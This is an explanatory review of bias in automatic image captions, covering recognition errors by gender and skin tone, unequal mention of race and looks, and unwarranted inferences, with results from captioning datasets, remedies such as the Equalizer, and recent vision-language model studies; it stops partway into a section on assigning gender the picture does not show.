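# Bias in automatic captions of people: recognition errors, unequal mention of race and gender, and unwarranted speculation

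## How captioning systems describe people, and what counts as bias

Image captioning systems automatically write a sentence or paragraph describing a picture. Their best-known use is alt text, the description attached to an image on a website or in an app, which a screen reader speaks aloud for blind and low-vision users. Search engines also index pictures by their captions, and AI assistants describe photographs when users ask. Many of these pictures show people, so a captioning system must choose whether to call someone a "man", "woman" or "person", whether to mention skin colour, and whether to use words such as "smiling", "elderly" or "nurse". Researchers have found that these choices often vary with the group the person appears to belong to. The concern is greatest when they vary with a protected attribute, meaning a characteristic such as gender, race, age or disability on which unequal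 treatment is a worry.

### How a system writes a caption

The older design puts two neural networks in a row. Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues (2014), in *Show and Tell*, built the classic version. A convolutional network, of the kind that sorts pictures into categories, condensed the photograph into a list of numbers. A recurrent network, which keeps a running memory of the words so far, turned those numbers into English one word at a time. At every step it gave each word in its dictionary a probability, given the picture and the words already written. The probability of a whole sentence S for an image I is the product of the steps:

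p(S | I) = p(S₁ | I) · p(S₂ | I, S₁) · p(S₃ | I, S₁, S₂) · …

Training increased this product for sentences people had written about the training pictures. To caption a new picture, the system searched for a sentence with a high product, keeping the 20 best unfinished sentences at each step.

Every factor after the first depends on the earlier words as well as the picture. Once a caption begins "A woman", a word that seldom followed "woman" in the training captions becomes less likely, even if the picture supports it. The earlier words could have a strong influence in this design because the recurrent network received the picture only once, before the first word. Vinyals and colleagues had tried supplying the picture at every step but got worse results.

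Captioning systems later moved to transformers, the architecture behind today's language models (Sarto, Cornia and Cucchiara, 2025, *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs*). Since about 2023, the usual captioner has been a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text. The model in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) has three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into a series of vectors, one for each small patch. A projector, a small network, maps each vector into the space that the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the converted patches as if they were words, together with the user's question.

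Because the request is now part of the input, the same model can write one line or five paragraphs, or answer a question about what the man on the left does for a living. Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, describes this as a shift from systems built for one task and trained on fairly small datasets to general assistants that follow instructions. Vo also points out that the language model adds broad knowledge of the world. That knowledge comes from text, including what people have written about men, women, nurses and immigrants. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, the language model had learned from text alone, and the researchers trained only the projector. They also ran every test again without the image to see how much it had contributed to the answers.

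Caption length also affects how people are described. Captions in the standard dataset of the 2010s average 10 words, which leaves room for a person, an action and a place. A paragraph-long caption needs more detail, and when a person is in view, the obvious details are clothes, hair, mood and a guess at the occasion. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) compared machine captions with the original alt text of web images and found that the machine captions scored as markedly more positive in tone. It attributes the difference to longer captions having more space for positive expressions.

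The best captioning models can now describe pictures about as well as people can. *CapArena* (Cheng, Song and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 6,000 judgements in which annotators compared two detailed captions of the same picture. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, matched or beat the human writers, though most open-source models trailed. The annotators judged precision and informativeness, not whether captions treat the people in different pictures alike, and rewarding informativeness may encourage guessing. In one comparison, the annotators preferred a caption that called a figure in a mural possibly a deity or spiritual figure over one that called it a woman. That is reasonable for a mural, but preferring the more specific word is riskier when the picture is a photograph of a stranger.

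### Captions compared with tags

An image tagger labels a picture with separate words, such as "person", "bicycle" and "street". *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* (Wang, Barocas and colleagues, 2022) describes how captioning differs from tagging, and each difference can introduce bias.

A caption mentions what is salient in a picture and leaves out the rest, and salience is a matter of judgement. A system might mention a paintbrush only when a light-skinned person holds it, an example from Wang and colleagues, or mention a football only when it is beside someone who looks masculine. Even people who describe pictures carefully disagree about what is salient. When Cheng and colleagues gave 400 comparisons to different annotators, the annotators agreed on 78% of them, and most of the disagreements were about which part of the picture to emphasise.

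The grammar of a caption also ties adjectives and verbs to particular people. The tags "woman", "man", "laptop" and "smiling" leave open who is smiling and who is using the laptop, but a sentence has to specify both. Over thousands of captions, some adjectives and verbs may be applied mostly to one group.

A tagger usually picks words from a fixed list, so its developers can read the list and remove any insults. But a captioner can use any word in the language and can combine harmless words into a harmful sentence, so nobody can review its output in advance.

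Captioning and tagging differ less over salience than it appears. In *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, which shares four authors with Wang and colleagues' paper, Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023) hold that tagging is also about salience and that object recognition is the task that aims at completeness. Wang and colleagues accept that a tagger could be built to pick out the important things, but observe that actual taggers tend to return the tags with the highest confidence scores.

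### The captions that systems learn from

Three datasets recur throughout the research. COCO, short for Common Objects in Context, supplies 123,287 training and validation photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr. Each has five captions written by workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Researchers use these reference captions to train systems and to score the captions the systems produce. *Microsoft COCO Captions* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2015) lists the instructions. Workers had to describe all the important parts of the scene in at least eight words and leave out unimportant details, proper names, anything a person might say, and anything that might have happened earlier or might happen later. No instruction deals with gender, race, age or looks, so each worker decided whether a person's skin colour was an important part of the scene.

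Chen and colleagues also offer a simple way to quantify such decisions. For any word, let p be the probability that a person uses it when the thing it refers to is in the picture. p is high for "elephant", which hardly anyone leaves out, and low for an adjective like "bright", which people use inconsistently. Words for race and looks are similarly optional. If p for "Black", given a Black man, is higher than p for "white", given a white man, the captions mention race more often for Black men than for white men, even though each caption may be accurate.

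Flickr30K is smaller and centres on people. In *From image descriptions to visual denotations*, Young, Lai and colleagues gathered 158,915 crowdsourced captions, five for each of 31,783 photographs mostly of everyday activities and events.

Sharma, Ding and colleagues (2018), in *Conceptual Captions*, built a large dataset by extracting image descriptions from billions of web pages and filtering them with a program. Google's project page lists 3,318,333 training pairs, each an image with one caption adapted from its alt text. Nobody had enforced a standard for that text, and the captions range from plain description to advertising copy. The program also replaced names with categories, so a film star's name became "actor". A picture of a face can therefore have a caption that states a job the picture doesn't show, and a system trained on such pairs may learn to add jobs to its own captions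 without visual evidence.

### Who appears in COCO

Comparing groups requires knowing which group each pictured person belongs to. Earlier researchers inferred gender from the reference captions, marking an image as male if any of its captions said "man". This method is awkward for a study of captions because the labels reflect the caption writers' assumptions.

In 2021 Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky published skin type and gender labels made from the pictures themselves, in *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning*. They took the 40,504 images in COCO's 2014 validation set and kept every person whose bounding box (the rectangle drawn around a figure) covered at least 5,500 pixels, which left 28,315 people in 15,762 images. Three Mechanical Turk workers labeled each person's skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use and which runs from 1 (lightest) to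 6 (darkest), and gave a binary gender. Workers could answer "unsure" to either question, and the researchers used the majority answer. To screen out careless work, the researchers mixed five pictures with known answers into every batch of 50.

The labels record perceived gender and perceived skin tone, which may differ from how the people identify. Males make up 47.4% of the people and females 23.7%. Another 26.6% were labeled "unsure", and 2.2% had no consensus. Lighter-skinned people (skin types 1 to 3) make up 61.0% of the total, and darker-skinned people (types 4 to 6) make up 8.1%.

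Captions describe whole images, so Zhao and colleagues also labelled each image, usually according to the largest person in it. Darker-skinned women are the subject of 226 images, or 1.4%. A captioning error that affected one in a hundred of these images would appear about twice in the set, too rarely to compare with the rate for other groups. The image labels also give reason to doubt the older method of inferring gender from captions. Of 5,413 images whose gender had been inferred that way, the new labels matched 66.3% and contradicted 1.4%. The other 32.3% could not reliably be given a single gender, for instance because the person was too small or because men and women appeared together.

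Researchers still use these labels to test newer models. *BioPro* (2025) divides COCO images into 10,780 with a definite gender and 3,410 marked "unsure", and tests whether a vision-language model avoids gendered words when the image leaves a person's gender unclear.

### Who is harmed, and how

A biased caption can affect both the person in the picture and the reader. The person in the picture usually never sees the caption and so has no chance to correct it. The reader may be blind and have no other access to the image. Wang and colleagues measure only harms to the people depicted, as does most research on bias in captions.

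The usual concern with captions is representational harm, which occurs when a system portrays some social groups less favourably than others and so affects what people believe about them. Katzman and colleagues describe it as a harm to the group's standing that affects all its members, including those nobody has photographed. Captioning rarely causes allocational harm, in which members of a group lose access to an opportunity or resource, such as a job or a loan.

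Wang and colleagues use five types that Katzman and colleagues devised for image tagging. Three of the example captions below adapt cases from Katzman and colleagues, and the other two are invented.

- Denying people the ability to self-identify means imposing an identity on someone who had no say in it: "A woman waits for a bus", of a person who is non-binary.
- Reifying social groups means presenting the link between a group and a certain look as a fact of nature: "A man with typically Asian features reads a newspaper."
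- Stereotyping applies an oversimplified belief about a group: "A nurse talks to a patient", of a woman who is a doctor.
- Erasing fails to recognise a group or what belongs to it: "People walk down a street", of suffragists on a march.
- Demeaning treats a group as less worthy of respect: "A woman in a costume", of a bride in the wedding dress of her religious community.

The list is not entirely settled. In their published version, Katzman and colleagues count four representational harms and treat the denial of self-identification separately, as a harm to an individual that can cause any of the others. They also warn that it is not possible to tell from a measurement alone which harm it concerns. A difference in how often captions use the word "beautiful" could be evidence of stereotyping or of demeaning, depending on the argument that goes with it. It therefore helps to sort biases first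 by something more concrete, such as what the caption gets wrong.

### Four forms of bias in one photograph

In a hypothetical photograph, two people stand behind a table of seedlings at an open-air market. A Black woman with cropped hair holds a clipboard on the left, and a white man holds a watering can on the right. Both wear raincoats and have told the photographer how they identify. Nothing in the picture shows their jobs or whether they know each other. A fair caption would be "Two people in raincoats stand behind a table of seedlings, one with a clipboard and one with a watering can." Each of the four captions below has a different problem.

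| Form of bias | Caption | The fault |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong gender | "Two men in raincoats stand behind a table of seedlings." | The caption is false about the woman. |
| Race named for one person only | "A Black woman with a clipboard and a man with a watering can stand behind a table." | Everything in it is true, but only her race appears. |
| Looks described for one person only | "A slim, pretty woman with a clipboard and a man with a watering can stand behind a table." | Her body and face receive comment; his do not. |
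| Job invented | "A market gardener and his assistant stand behind a table of seedlings." | The picture shows neither the jobs nor who works for whom. |

"Two men" is a recognition error, which can be detected using only a gender label for each person. The usual measure is the gender error rate, the share of captions that give a person the gender opposite to the label. A higher rate for one group than for another is evidence of bias.

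Such a check can't detect bias in "a Black woman and a man", because the caption contains no mistake. The relevant measure is the mention rate, the share of captions of a group's members that state a given attribute. One lopsided caption may be due to chance, so researchers have to compare groups' mention rates over many pictures. Comments on looks require the same comparison, but they are harder to assess because "pretty" is an opinion that no label can confirm.

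Describing the pair as "the gardener and his assistant" is an unwarranted inference, a statement about a person that the picture does not support. It would be unwarranted even if the man were a market gardener, since the system had no way of knowing. A hallucination, by contrast, mentions something that is visible in principle but absent from the picture, such as a wheelbarrow beside the table. Anyone who can see the photograph can rule out the wheelbarrow, but to judge the job descriptions, annotators must first agree on how much can be inferred from a clipboard and a watering can. The inference becomes group bias when the system repeatedly describes the women in such pictures as the assistants.

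The forms of bias also need different fixes. A vision model that recognised people perfectly would correct "two men" but could leave the other three captions unchanged.

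## Lower recognition accuracy for some groups

Recognition errors, such as calling a woman a man, are the easiest bias in captions to count because the picture shows which word is right. Captioning systems of the 2010s made these errors several times more often with women than with men. Current vision-language models seldom make them in ordinary captions, but some still strongly favor one gender when a task forces them to choose a pronoun, and some do badly on older or darker-skinned people when researchers ask directly about age or skin tone.

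This section covers only pictures with visible evidence for the correct description. If a helmet and goggles hide a snowboarder's gender, the caption "man" is a guess rather than a misreading, and guesses need a different remedy.

### Measuring the error

The gender error rate counts only words for the opposite gender as errors, not neutral words such as "person" or "player". A system could therefore get a perfect score by never using a gendered word, so researchers usually report how many captions in each group were correct, wrong and neutral.

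Accuracy also needs to be reported separately for women and men, because most test sets contain far more men. Suppose a test set has 250 pictures of women and 750 of men. Three systems use a gendered word for every person, and each chooses the correct word for 900 of the 1,000 people.

| System | Women called "woman" | Women called "man" | Men called "man" | Men called "woman" | Error rate, women | Error rate, men | Ratio of "woman" to "man" captions |
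|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 225 | 25 | 675 | 75 | 10% | 10% | 0.43 |
| B | 160 | 90 | 740 | 10 | 36% | 1.3% | 0.20 |
| C | 200 | 50 | 700 | 50 | 20% | 6.7% | 0.33 |

Systems A and B have the same overall accuracy, but System A makes errors at the same rate for women and men, while System B misnames more than a third of the women and hardly any of the men.

The last column gives the number of captions naming women divided by the number naming men. The true ratio in this test set is 0.33. System B's ratio is well below this because it labels many women as men but few men as women. The ratio is a quick check on whether captions underreport women, but it is a poor measure of individual errors. System C matches the true ratio exactly while mislabeling women at three times the rate for men, because its 50 errors in each direction cancel out. System A misses the true ratio even though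 its error rates for women and men are equal.

A captioning system can also choose the correct word based on the wrong part of the picture. *Women also Snowboard* (Burns, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) tested for this by mapping which regions of the picture most influenced the word "man" or "woman". One method, Grad-CAM, works backwards through the network to estimate each region's contribution to the word. Another blanks out one square of the picture at a time and records how far the word's probability falls. A picture counts as a hit if the most influential point lies inside the outline of a person, and the score is the share of pictures that are hits.

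### Why a snowboard leads to the word "man"

Burns and colleagues further trained Show and Tell, a 2014 captioning system by Vinyals and colleagues, on COCO pictures whose human-written captions mention a man or a woman but not both. In this subset, men outnumber women by roughly three to one, and some objects appear mostly with one gender.

Training rewards a system for producing the word in the human caption, regardless of which part of the picture led to it. If most snowboarders in the training pictures are men, the board alone is good evidence for the word "man". A test set drawn from the same collection has the same skew, so a system that relies on the board will usually be right on the test set too, but it will mislabel women who snowboard as men.

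In one example from the study, the ordinary system captioned an image of a woman at a desk "A man sitting at a desk with a laptop computer", and the heat map for "man" was centred on the laptop. For a man holding a tennis racquet, the system produced the correct word, but the heat map was again centred away from the person. Relying on the surroundings also made the system's captions more unbalanced by gender than human ones. Among captions that mention a person and a motorcycle, 40% of the human ones use a male word, compared with 81% of the ordinary system's.

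Tang, Du and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Captioning Systems*, argue that gender errors come mainly from how the systems use the picture, and that the words already written in the caption matter little. Those words influence every later word, but in COCO captions the gendered word comes second on average, usually after "a" or "the", and neither of those favours a gender. This is a good argument against stereotyped wording as the cause, but it doesn't rule out a simpler effect of language. "A man" is a more common opening than "a woman" in the training captions, so when a person's gender is unclear from the picture, a system may favour "man" whatever the surroundings.

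### The Equalizer

Burns and colleagues proposed a remedy called the Equalizer, which adds two penalties to ordinary training. One discourages the system from inferring gender from the surroundings, and the other encourages it to tell women and men apart when the person is visible.

The Appearance Confusion Loss requires a second copy of each training picture, I′, in which the person's outline is filled with the picture's average colour. Only the surroundings remain, so "woman" and "man" ought to be equally likely. Wherever the human caption has a gendered word, the penalty is the distance between the two probabilities:

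C = | p(woman | I′, earlier words) − p(man | I′, earlier words) |

If the system still gives "man" a probability of 0.6 and "woman" 0.1 for a masked picture with a snowboard, the penalty is 0.5. The penalty is zero when the two probabilities are equal. The system trains as usual on all the other words in these captions, so it still learns to name the dog or frisbee that remains in view.

The Confident Loss applies to the complete picture, I. When the human caption has "woman", the penalty is a quotient:

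F = p(man | I, earlier words) / (p(woman | I, earlier words) + ε)

The small number ε prevents division by zero, and for a man the two probabilities are swapped. The penalty depends only on how the probability of "woman" compares with that of "man", so a system can strongly prefer "person" without any extra penalty, provided it favours the right gender over the wrong one. For example, the quotient is about 0.4 whether the probabilities are 0.5 for "woman", 0.2 for "man" and 0.3 for "person", or 0.05, 0.02 and 0.93.

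Training minimises the sum of the ordinary loss L_CE, which measures how poorly the system predicts the human caption, and the averages of the two penalties:

L = L_CE + 10 · L_AC + L_Con

The researchers chose the weight of 10 by trying different values on a separate set of pictures. They compared the Equalizer with the ordinary system and two simpler remedies. One balanced the numbers of women and men in the training data, and the other multiplied the ordinary penalty for getting a gendered word wrong by ten. The figures below are percentages of captions.

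| System | Women: correct | Women: wrong | Women: neutral | Men: correct | Men: wrong | Men: neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 46.3 | 34.1 | 19.6 | 75.1 | 4.2 | 20.7 |
| Equal numbers | 47.7 | 33.8 | 18.5 | 75.9 | 4.4 | 19.7 |
| Heavier penalty | 60.6 | 29.8 | 9.6 | 87.8 | 7.0 | 5.2 |
| Equalizer | 57.4 | 13.0 | 29.6 | 59.0 | 4.6 | 36.4 |

The ordinary system mistook about a third of the women for men, eight times its error rate for men. Its overall error rate was only 12.8% because the test set contained so many men. On a set with 500 women and 500 men, its error rate was 19.3%. The Equalizer lowered these overall rates to 7.0% and 8.1%.

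Balancing the numbers of women and men in the training set barely helped. The researchers suggest this is because a balanced set can still show women mostly with umbrellas and men mostly with motorcycles. Balancing every combination of person and object would be impractical. The heavier penalty made the system choose a gender more often, which raised the number of correct words but left the error rate for women close to 30%.

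The Equalizer model lowered the error rate for women by 21 percentage points, but only about half of that drop came from better recognition. Correct words replaced errors in 11 of those points, and more cautious, neutral words replaced them in the other 10. The error rate for men stayed about the same, while the share of captions calling them "man" fell by 16 points in favor of words such as "person".

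Some of that caution affected pictures in which the person's gender was clear. A shorter workshop version of *Women also Snowboard* (Hendricks, Burns and colleagues, 2018) reports results for pictures where at least four of the five human captions mention gender. The ordinary system correctly identified 86.2% of the men and 62.8% of the women. The Equalizer's figures were 75.9% and 74.6%, so it narrowed the gap partly by doing worse on men. On the main test set, the ratio of women to men in the Equalizer's captions was 0.437, close to the human captions' 0.466, while the ordinary system's was 0.265.

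The heat maps improved less than the words. In the workshop version, the hottest point fell on a person in 40.7% of pictures for the ordinary system and 48.7% for the Equalizer, compared with roughly 20% for a point chosen at random. The system with the heavier penalty scored 46.0%, nearly as high as the Equalizer, but misnamed far more women, so a good score on this test evidently doesn't guarantee a low error rate. The maps are also only eight squares along each side, so some of the points counted as misses may have been close to a person.

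The Equalizer's results also varied by object. Burns and colleagues found that it cut the error rate from 30.3% to 17.6% in pictures with umbrellas and from 27.7% to 18.1% in pictures with kitchens, but the rate rose slightly in pictures with snowboards, from 7.3% to 8.1%. A version trained without the Appearance Confusion Loss had the lowest error rate for snowboards, at 3.1%.

The gender labels in this experiment came from the human captions, not the pictures, so some of the "errors" may involve people whose gender was hard to see. Later researchers also found that the Equalizer increased gender bias in the rest of the caption.

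### Tests that reverse the usual pairings

Tang and colleagues built tests that penalise reliance on the surroundings. They used pictures of one person and took gender from the human captions, then had three people check 400 of the labels. The check confirmed 92% of the labels for women and 95% of those for men. For each of COCO's 80 object categories, they then calculated how strongly it leans towards men:

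bias rate = pictures with a man / (pictures with a man + pictures with a woman)

A rate of 0.5 would mean an object appears equally often with men and women. The average rate in the training data was 0.65, and nine in ten objects appeared more often with men.

The first test set, COCO-GB V1, has 500 pictures of women and 500 of men, chosen so that each object appears about as often with women as with men. The average bias rate fell to 0.52. Because the pictures come from COCO's standard test set, researchers can use COCO-GB V1 to test existing systems without retraining them.

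COCO-GB V2 goes further by dividing COCO into new training and test sets. The researchers started with the objects most skewed toward one gender and moved pictures into the test set so that its pairings of gender and object differed as much as possible from those in training. A system still learns what a skateboard is, but it trains mostly on pictures of men with skateboards and then has to describe women with them in the test.

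Tang and colleagues found that the average gender error rate of the captioning systems they tested rose from 7.7% on the standard test set to 12.1% on COCO-GB V1. On V1, the systems got the gender wrong for an average of 16.7% of women and 7.7% of men. Nearly all of them did worse on women. One exception was a version of LRCN, an older system, which got the gender wrong for 15.5% of men and 11.3% of women.

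Error rates for women varied widely with the system's design. Some systems use an attention mechanism, which gives each region of the picture a weight for every word in the caption. Those that relied on attention alone misnamed 22.6% of women on average, compared with 15.8% for systems without it. Tang and colleagues suggest that attention makes it easier to learn both visual concepts and misleading links with the surroundings. Two systems that also used an object detector, a separate program that locates people and things, misnamed about 9% of women.

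The usual scores for caption quality barely reflected these errors. Most of them compare a caption's wording with human reference captions, and "man" in place of "woman" changes only one word. The system with the highest error rate for women, 26.8%, had a respectable score on CIDEr, the most widely used measure of this kind. Training systems to raise their CIDEr scores directly increased the share of women misnamed in three of the four designs that Tang and colleagues tried, by 5.1 percentage points on average. In the fourth, LRCN, errors on men increased instead.

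Their remedy, Guided Attention Image Captioning, needs no outlines of people. During training, the system writes a caption and records which parts of the image it attended to most when choosing the gendered word. It then erases those parts and captions the image again. In this second caption, it is trained to use a neutral word, such as "person" instead of "woman" or "child" instead of "girl".

The system captions a picture a second time with the part it relied on removed. If it relied on a laptop, the laptop is gone but the human caption still mentions one, so the second caption is a poor match and the penalty is high. If it relied on the person's appearance, the laptop is still there and the second caption can be almost right. The penalty therefore pushes the system's attention towards the person. A second version adds outlines of people for 10% of the training pictures and penalises attention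 outside them.

On COCO-GB V1, the method reduced the error rate for women from 25.1% to 16.9%, and to 13.1% with the outlines. The rate for men stayed close to 4%. Unlike the Equalizer, the system used neutral words less often for both groups, and it used correct words more often. CIDEr fell only from 95.1 to 93.7, or to 94.6 with the outlines. The system did about as well on COCO-GB V2 as on V1, while the other systems did worse on V2.

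But attention shifted only a little. The point of highest attention fell on the person in 61.1% of pictures before the change and 64.2% afterwards, so the drop in wrong words is better evidence that the remedy works than these maps are.

### Caption scores and skin tone

Most captions do not mention skin colour, so an error rate like the one for gender would be based on few captions. Zhao and colleagues therefore used their labels of perceived skin tone to compare overall caption quality. They trained six systems on COCO and scored the systems' captions for 10,969 pictures, each labelled as showing either lighter-skinned or darker-skinned people.

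Four of the six systems scored 1.9 to 3.2 points higher on CIDEr for images of lighter-skinned people. These four had overall scores above 90, so the gaps amount to a few percent. The two weakest systems showed no significant gap. On SPICE, a different score, no system showed a significant gap, and the differences ranged from −0.1 to 0.2 points.

The scores disagree because they count different things. CIDEr measures how many short runs of words a caption shares with the human captions of the same picture, with more weight on distinctive runs. SPICE breaks each caption into objects, their attributes and the relations between them, then compares those lists. For example, "A man rides a bike past a shop" and "A man is riding a bicycle past a store" share few runs of words, so CIDEr gives limited credit. Under SPICE, both captions contain a man, a bicycle, a shop and much the same relations.

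A CIDEr gap without a SPICE gap therefore suggests that the systems identified the contents of the pictures about equally well but matched people's wording better for lighter-skinned subjects. Zhao and colleagues interpret the gap this way, and they also noticed small differences in vocabulary, such as "road" in place of "street" for similar scenes. However, CIDEr would also fall if the people who captioned images of darker-skinned people agreed less with one another. Differences between the scenes could also contribute to the gap, since lighter-skinned people appeared more often with indoor objects and darker-skinned people tended to be further from the centre of the picture. The score comparison did not correct for either difference.

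The SPICE result also does not prove that the systems recognised people equally well. The score covers the whole scene, so correct details about a bench, a dog and a tree can offset a mistake about the person. The margins of error are also too narrow for a claim about darker-skinned people in general. They show how much the results varied across five training runs of each system, but not how much they would change with different pictures, and only 1,096 pictures showed darker-skinned people. The researchers called for more diverse data before anyone relied on such comparisons.

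COCO also did not represent well the web pictures that had begun to replace it in training. *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (Garcia, Hirota and colleagues, 2023) introduced PHASE, a set of labels for 35,347 people in 18,889 pictures from Conceptual Captions. Workers recorded each person's perceived age, gender, skin tone and ethnicity, along with emotion and activity. Men made up 63.6% of the people and women 35.1%. The gap in representation between people with lighter and darker skin was wider than in COCO.

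The workers agreed far more about gender than about skin type. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.89 for gender but only 0.24 for the six skin types. Grouping the skin types into "lighter" and "darker" raised agreement to 0.59. Accuracy gaps between the six skin types are therefore based on much less consistent labels than gaps between genders.

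Garcia and colleagues then tested two systems trained on Conceptual Captions. OFA gave the wrong gender in 4.3% of captions and ClipCap in 7.9%. The study doesn't break these rates down by gender, so it is unclear whether women still fared worse. Captions often omit age, skin tone and ethnicity, so the researchers had to measure bias for these attributes indirectly, from the other words in the captions.

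They also tested CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text and supplies the visual part of ClipCap. For each of 4,614 pictures, CLIP ranked all the captions by how well they fitted. The right caption was among the top ten for 63.1% of pictures of men and 59.1% of pictures of women. It was also among the top ten for 62.3% of pictures of darker-skinned people and 59.9% of pictures of lighter-skinned people. Garcia and colleagues suggest that captions tend to mention dark skin but not light skin, which makes the right caption easier to find for darker-skinned people. If so, their higher score comes from another bias in the captions rather than from better recognition.

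### How current models perform

The best recent evidence on gender shows a much smaller gap. *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia, 2026) tested six openly available vision-language models, including Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, on COCO pictures of 1,065 women and 1,065 men, each pictured alone. The gender labels came from Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky. A caption counted as wrong if it named the opposite gender or both genders.

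With no examples in the prompt, the error rates for women and men differed by less than two percentage points in every model. Idefics3 had the largest gap, with an error rate 1.69 points higher for women, equivalent to about 18 pictures. InternVL3.5 had no gap. A second dataset also showed gaps below two points, but it had only 119 women and 119 men, so a single picture changed an error rate by 0.84 points.

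The gap for the ordinary system in 2018 was 30 points. The two results aren't strictly comparable, since the pictures and labels differ, but those differences cannot plausibly explain such a large drop. The old figures are out of date, at least for clear pictures of one person. Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia did not test the strongest commercial models.

They also gave the models a task that allowed no neutral answer. They showed each model an image of a person at work with the beginning of a sentence, such as "The doctor and", and compared the probabilities of "his" and "her" as the next word. Large gaps reappeared on this task. For a professional pictured with another person, MiniCPM's error rate was 45 points higher for women than for men, while Phi-3.5-vision's was 36 points higher for men. Both had almost no gap in captions, so a good result in captioning doesn't guarantee one on other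 tasks. In a caption, a model can use "person" or base a gendered word on the figure in view, but when it completes a sentence about a doctor, it may rely more on what it learned from text.

#### Examples in the prompt

People often put a few captioned pictures in the prompt to show a model the style they want, a method called in-context learning. Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia varied the gender of the people in these examples. When the examples showed only men or only women, errors on the other gender generally increased.

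With no examples, Phi-3.5-vision's caption error rates for women and men were almost equal. The rate was 1.9 points higher for women than for men after eight examples showing only men, and 2.1 points higher for men after eight showing only women. Using equal numbers of male and female examples reduced the gap but did not remove it. The effect was much larger in the pronoun task, where the older model Qwen-VL, given pictures of two people, chose the wrong pronoun for 85.5% of women after eight male examples and for 9.7% after eight female ones.

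Some applications automatically pick the examples most similar to the new picture. In COCO, these examples mostly show men because most pictures in the collection do. This method was no fairer than choosing examples at random. Caption-quality scores again did not reflect the change. CLIPScore, which uses CLIP to measure how well a caption fits its picture, barely changed.

As a remedy, the researchers replaced the example photographs with synthetic pictures generated from the same captions. Most models then mentioned gender less often. Among the captions that still mentioned it, the gap shrank in three of the four models, but by less than one percentage point. The benefit is small, but the method requires few resources and no retraining.

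#### Changing attention without retraining

*ViD* (Zhao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) adjusts a vision-language model's attention while the model is writing. Attention determines how much each part of the picture or text influences the others. The method strengthens the flow of information from the picture to the words, so that what the model has learned about typical guards or nurses has less influence on its choice. The researchers adjust the early, middle and late layers of the language model separately, and found that the late layers matter most.

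Five patterns of attention were compared. With attention restricted to the picture alone, the model produced an identifiable gender in only 9.3% of cases. When information passed from the picture to the text, the figure stayed at 95.8%. General performance hardly changed. The score of LLaVA, a widely used open model from 2023, rose from 82.6% to 83.1% on a test of whether objects are present and fell from 32.4 to 31.8 on a test of academic knowledge.

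The study reports that ViD improved LLaVA's bias score on captions of COCO pictures from 0.6708 to 0.9978, where 1 is the best possible score. But the study's formula gives 0 for a correct gender and 1 for a wrong one, so a score of 0.9978 would mean that nearly every answer was wrong. The results make sense only if the reported score is instead the share of gendered answers that are correct.

A combined score can still hide unequal errors, as the 90% accuracy did for the three invented systems. The study doesn't give separate COCO error rates for women and men. It does compare how often the model gives male and female answers, and on COCO that balance moved slightly further from equal. ViD may well make gendered words more accurate, but these results don't establish that it makes accuracy more equal between women and men. The three models it was tested on also date from 2023, before much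 of the improvement that Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia measured.

#### Age and skin tone

Recent figures for age and skin tone come mainly from asking models direct questions rather than from captions. *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemini, Qwen, Phi and Gemma all identified gender well, with overall accuracy between 95.4% and 98.8%. They were much less accurate on age, even though any estimate within five years counted as correct. For people aged 70 and over, the three open models were right only 8.3% to 31.7% of the time. Gemini's accuracy ranged from 40.2% to 65.8% across the age groups.

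Captions rarely state an age in years, so a ten-year error in an age estimate may never appear in one. But a model that misclassifies many older people as middle-aged could still leave out "elderly" or choose the wrong word.

The skin-tone test asked models for one of the six Fitzpatrick types and accepted an answer one step away. For people of type 5, the second darkest, Phi was right 0% of the time and Qwen 5%, compared with 95.8% for Gemini. Qwen answered "type 3" for 96.2% of all people in the test. That answer counts as correct for types 2 to 4 and wrong for types 5 and 6, so the gap mostly reflects Qwen giving nearly everyone the same answer. This shows that Qwen cannot do the task, but it doesn't establish that Qwen's captions misdescribe darker-skinned people.

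Diffusion vision-language models, a newer design, start with a fully masked answer and fill in the words over many steps, while most models write from left to right. Atabuzzaman and Thomas (2026), in *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models*, asked such models to identify people's race and gender. The models had near-zero accuracy for some underrepresented racial groups, and their gender errors ran in opposite directions in different model families. The test asked for race directly, and a caption that leaves race out would not reveal this weakness.

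All the error rates so far group people by how they appear to others, not by how they identify. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) introduced FHIBE, a collection developed at Sony AI of 10,318 pictures of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas, who reported their own pronouns, age and ancestry. They all consented to the use of their pictures for testing AI and can withdraw at any time.

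About 45% of FHIBE's pictures come from Africa, compared with an estimated 3% of COCO's. The team tested models on a range of computer-vision tasks and found that they performed worse for older people, a bias the team describes as previously undocumented. The team tested general-purpose models with questions about pictures, not captions, so FHIBE does not yet provide a gender error rate for captions.

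It could support one for broad groups, but it is still too small for narrow groups. Dividing the people by age group, pronoun, ancestry and skin tone gives 1,234 combinations, and half of them have nine pictures or fewer.

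## Assigning a gender that the picture does not show

A firefighter in a helmet, mask and heavy coat could be a man or a woman. The caption "a man in firefighting gear" states a gender the picture does not show, even if the firefighter is a man. The gender error rate misses this fault because it compares the caption with a gender label, and this firefighter should be labelled "unsure". A better measure is how often captions use gendered words for people whose gender is unclear, and which gender those words indicate. Such people make up more than a quarter of those labelled in COCO.

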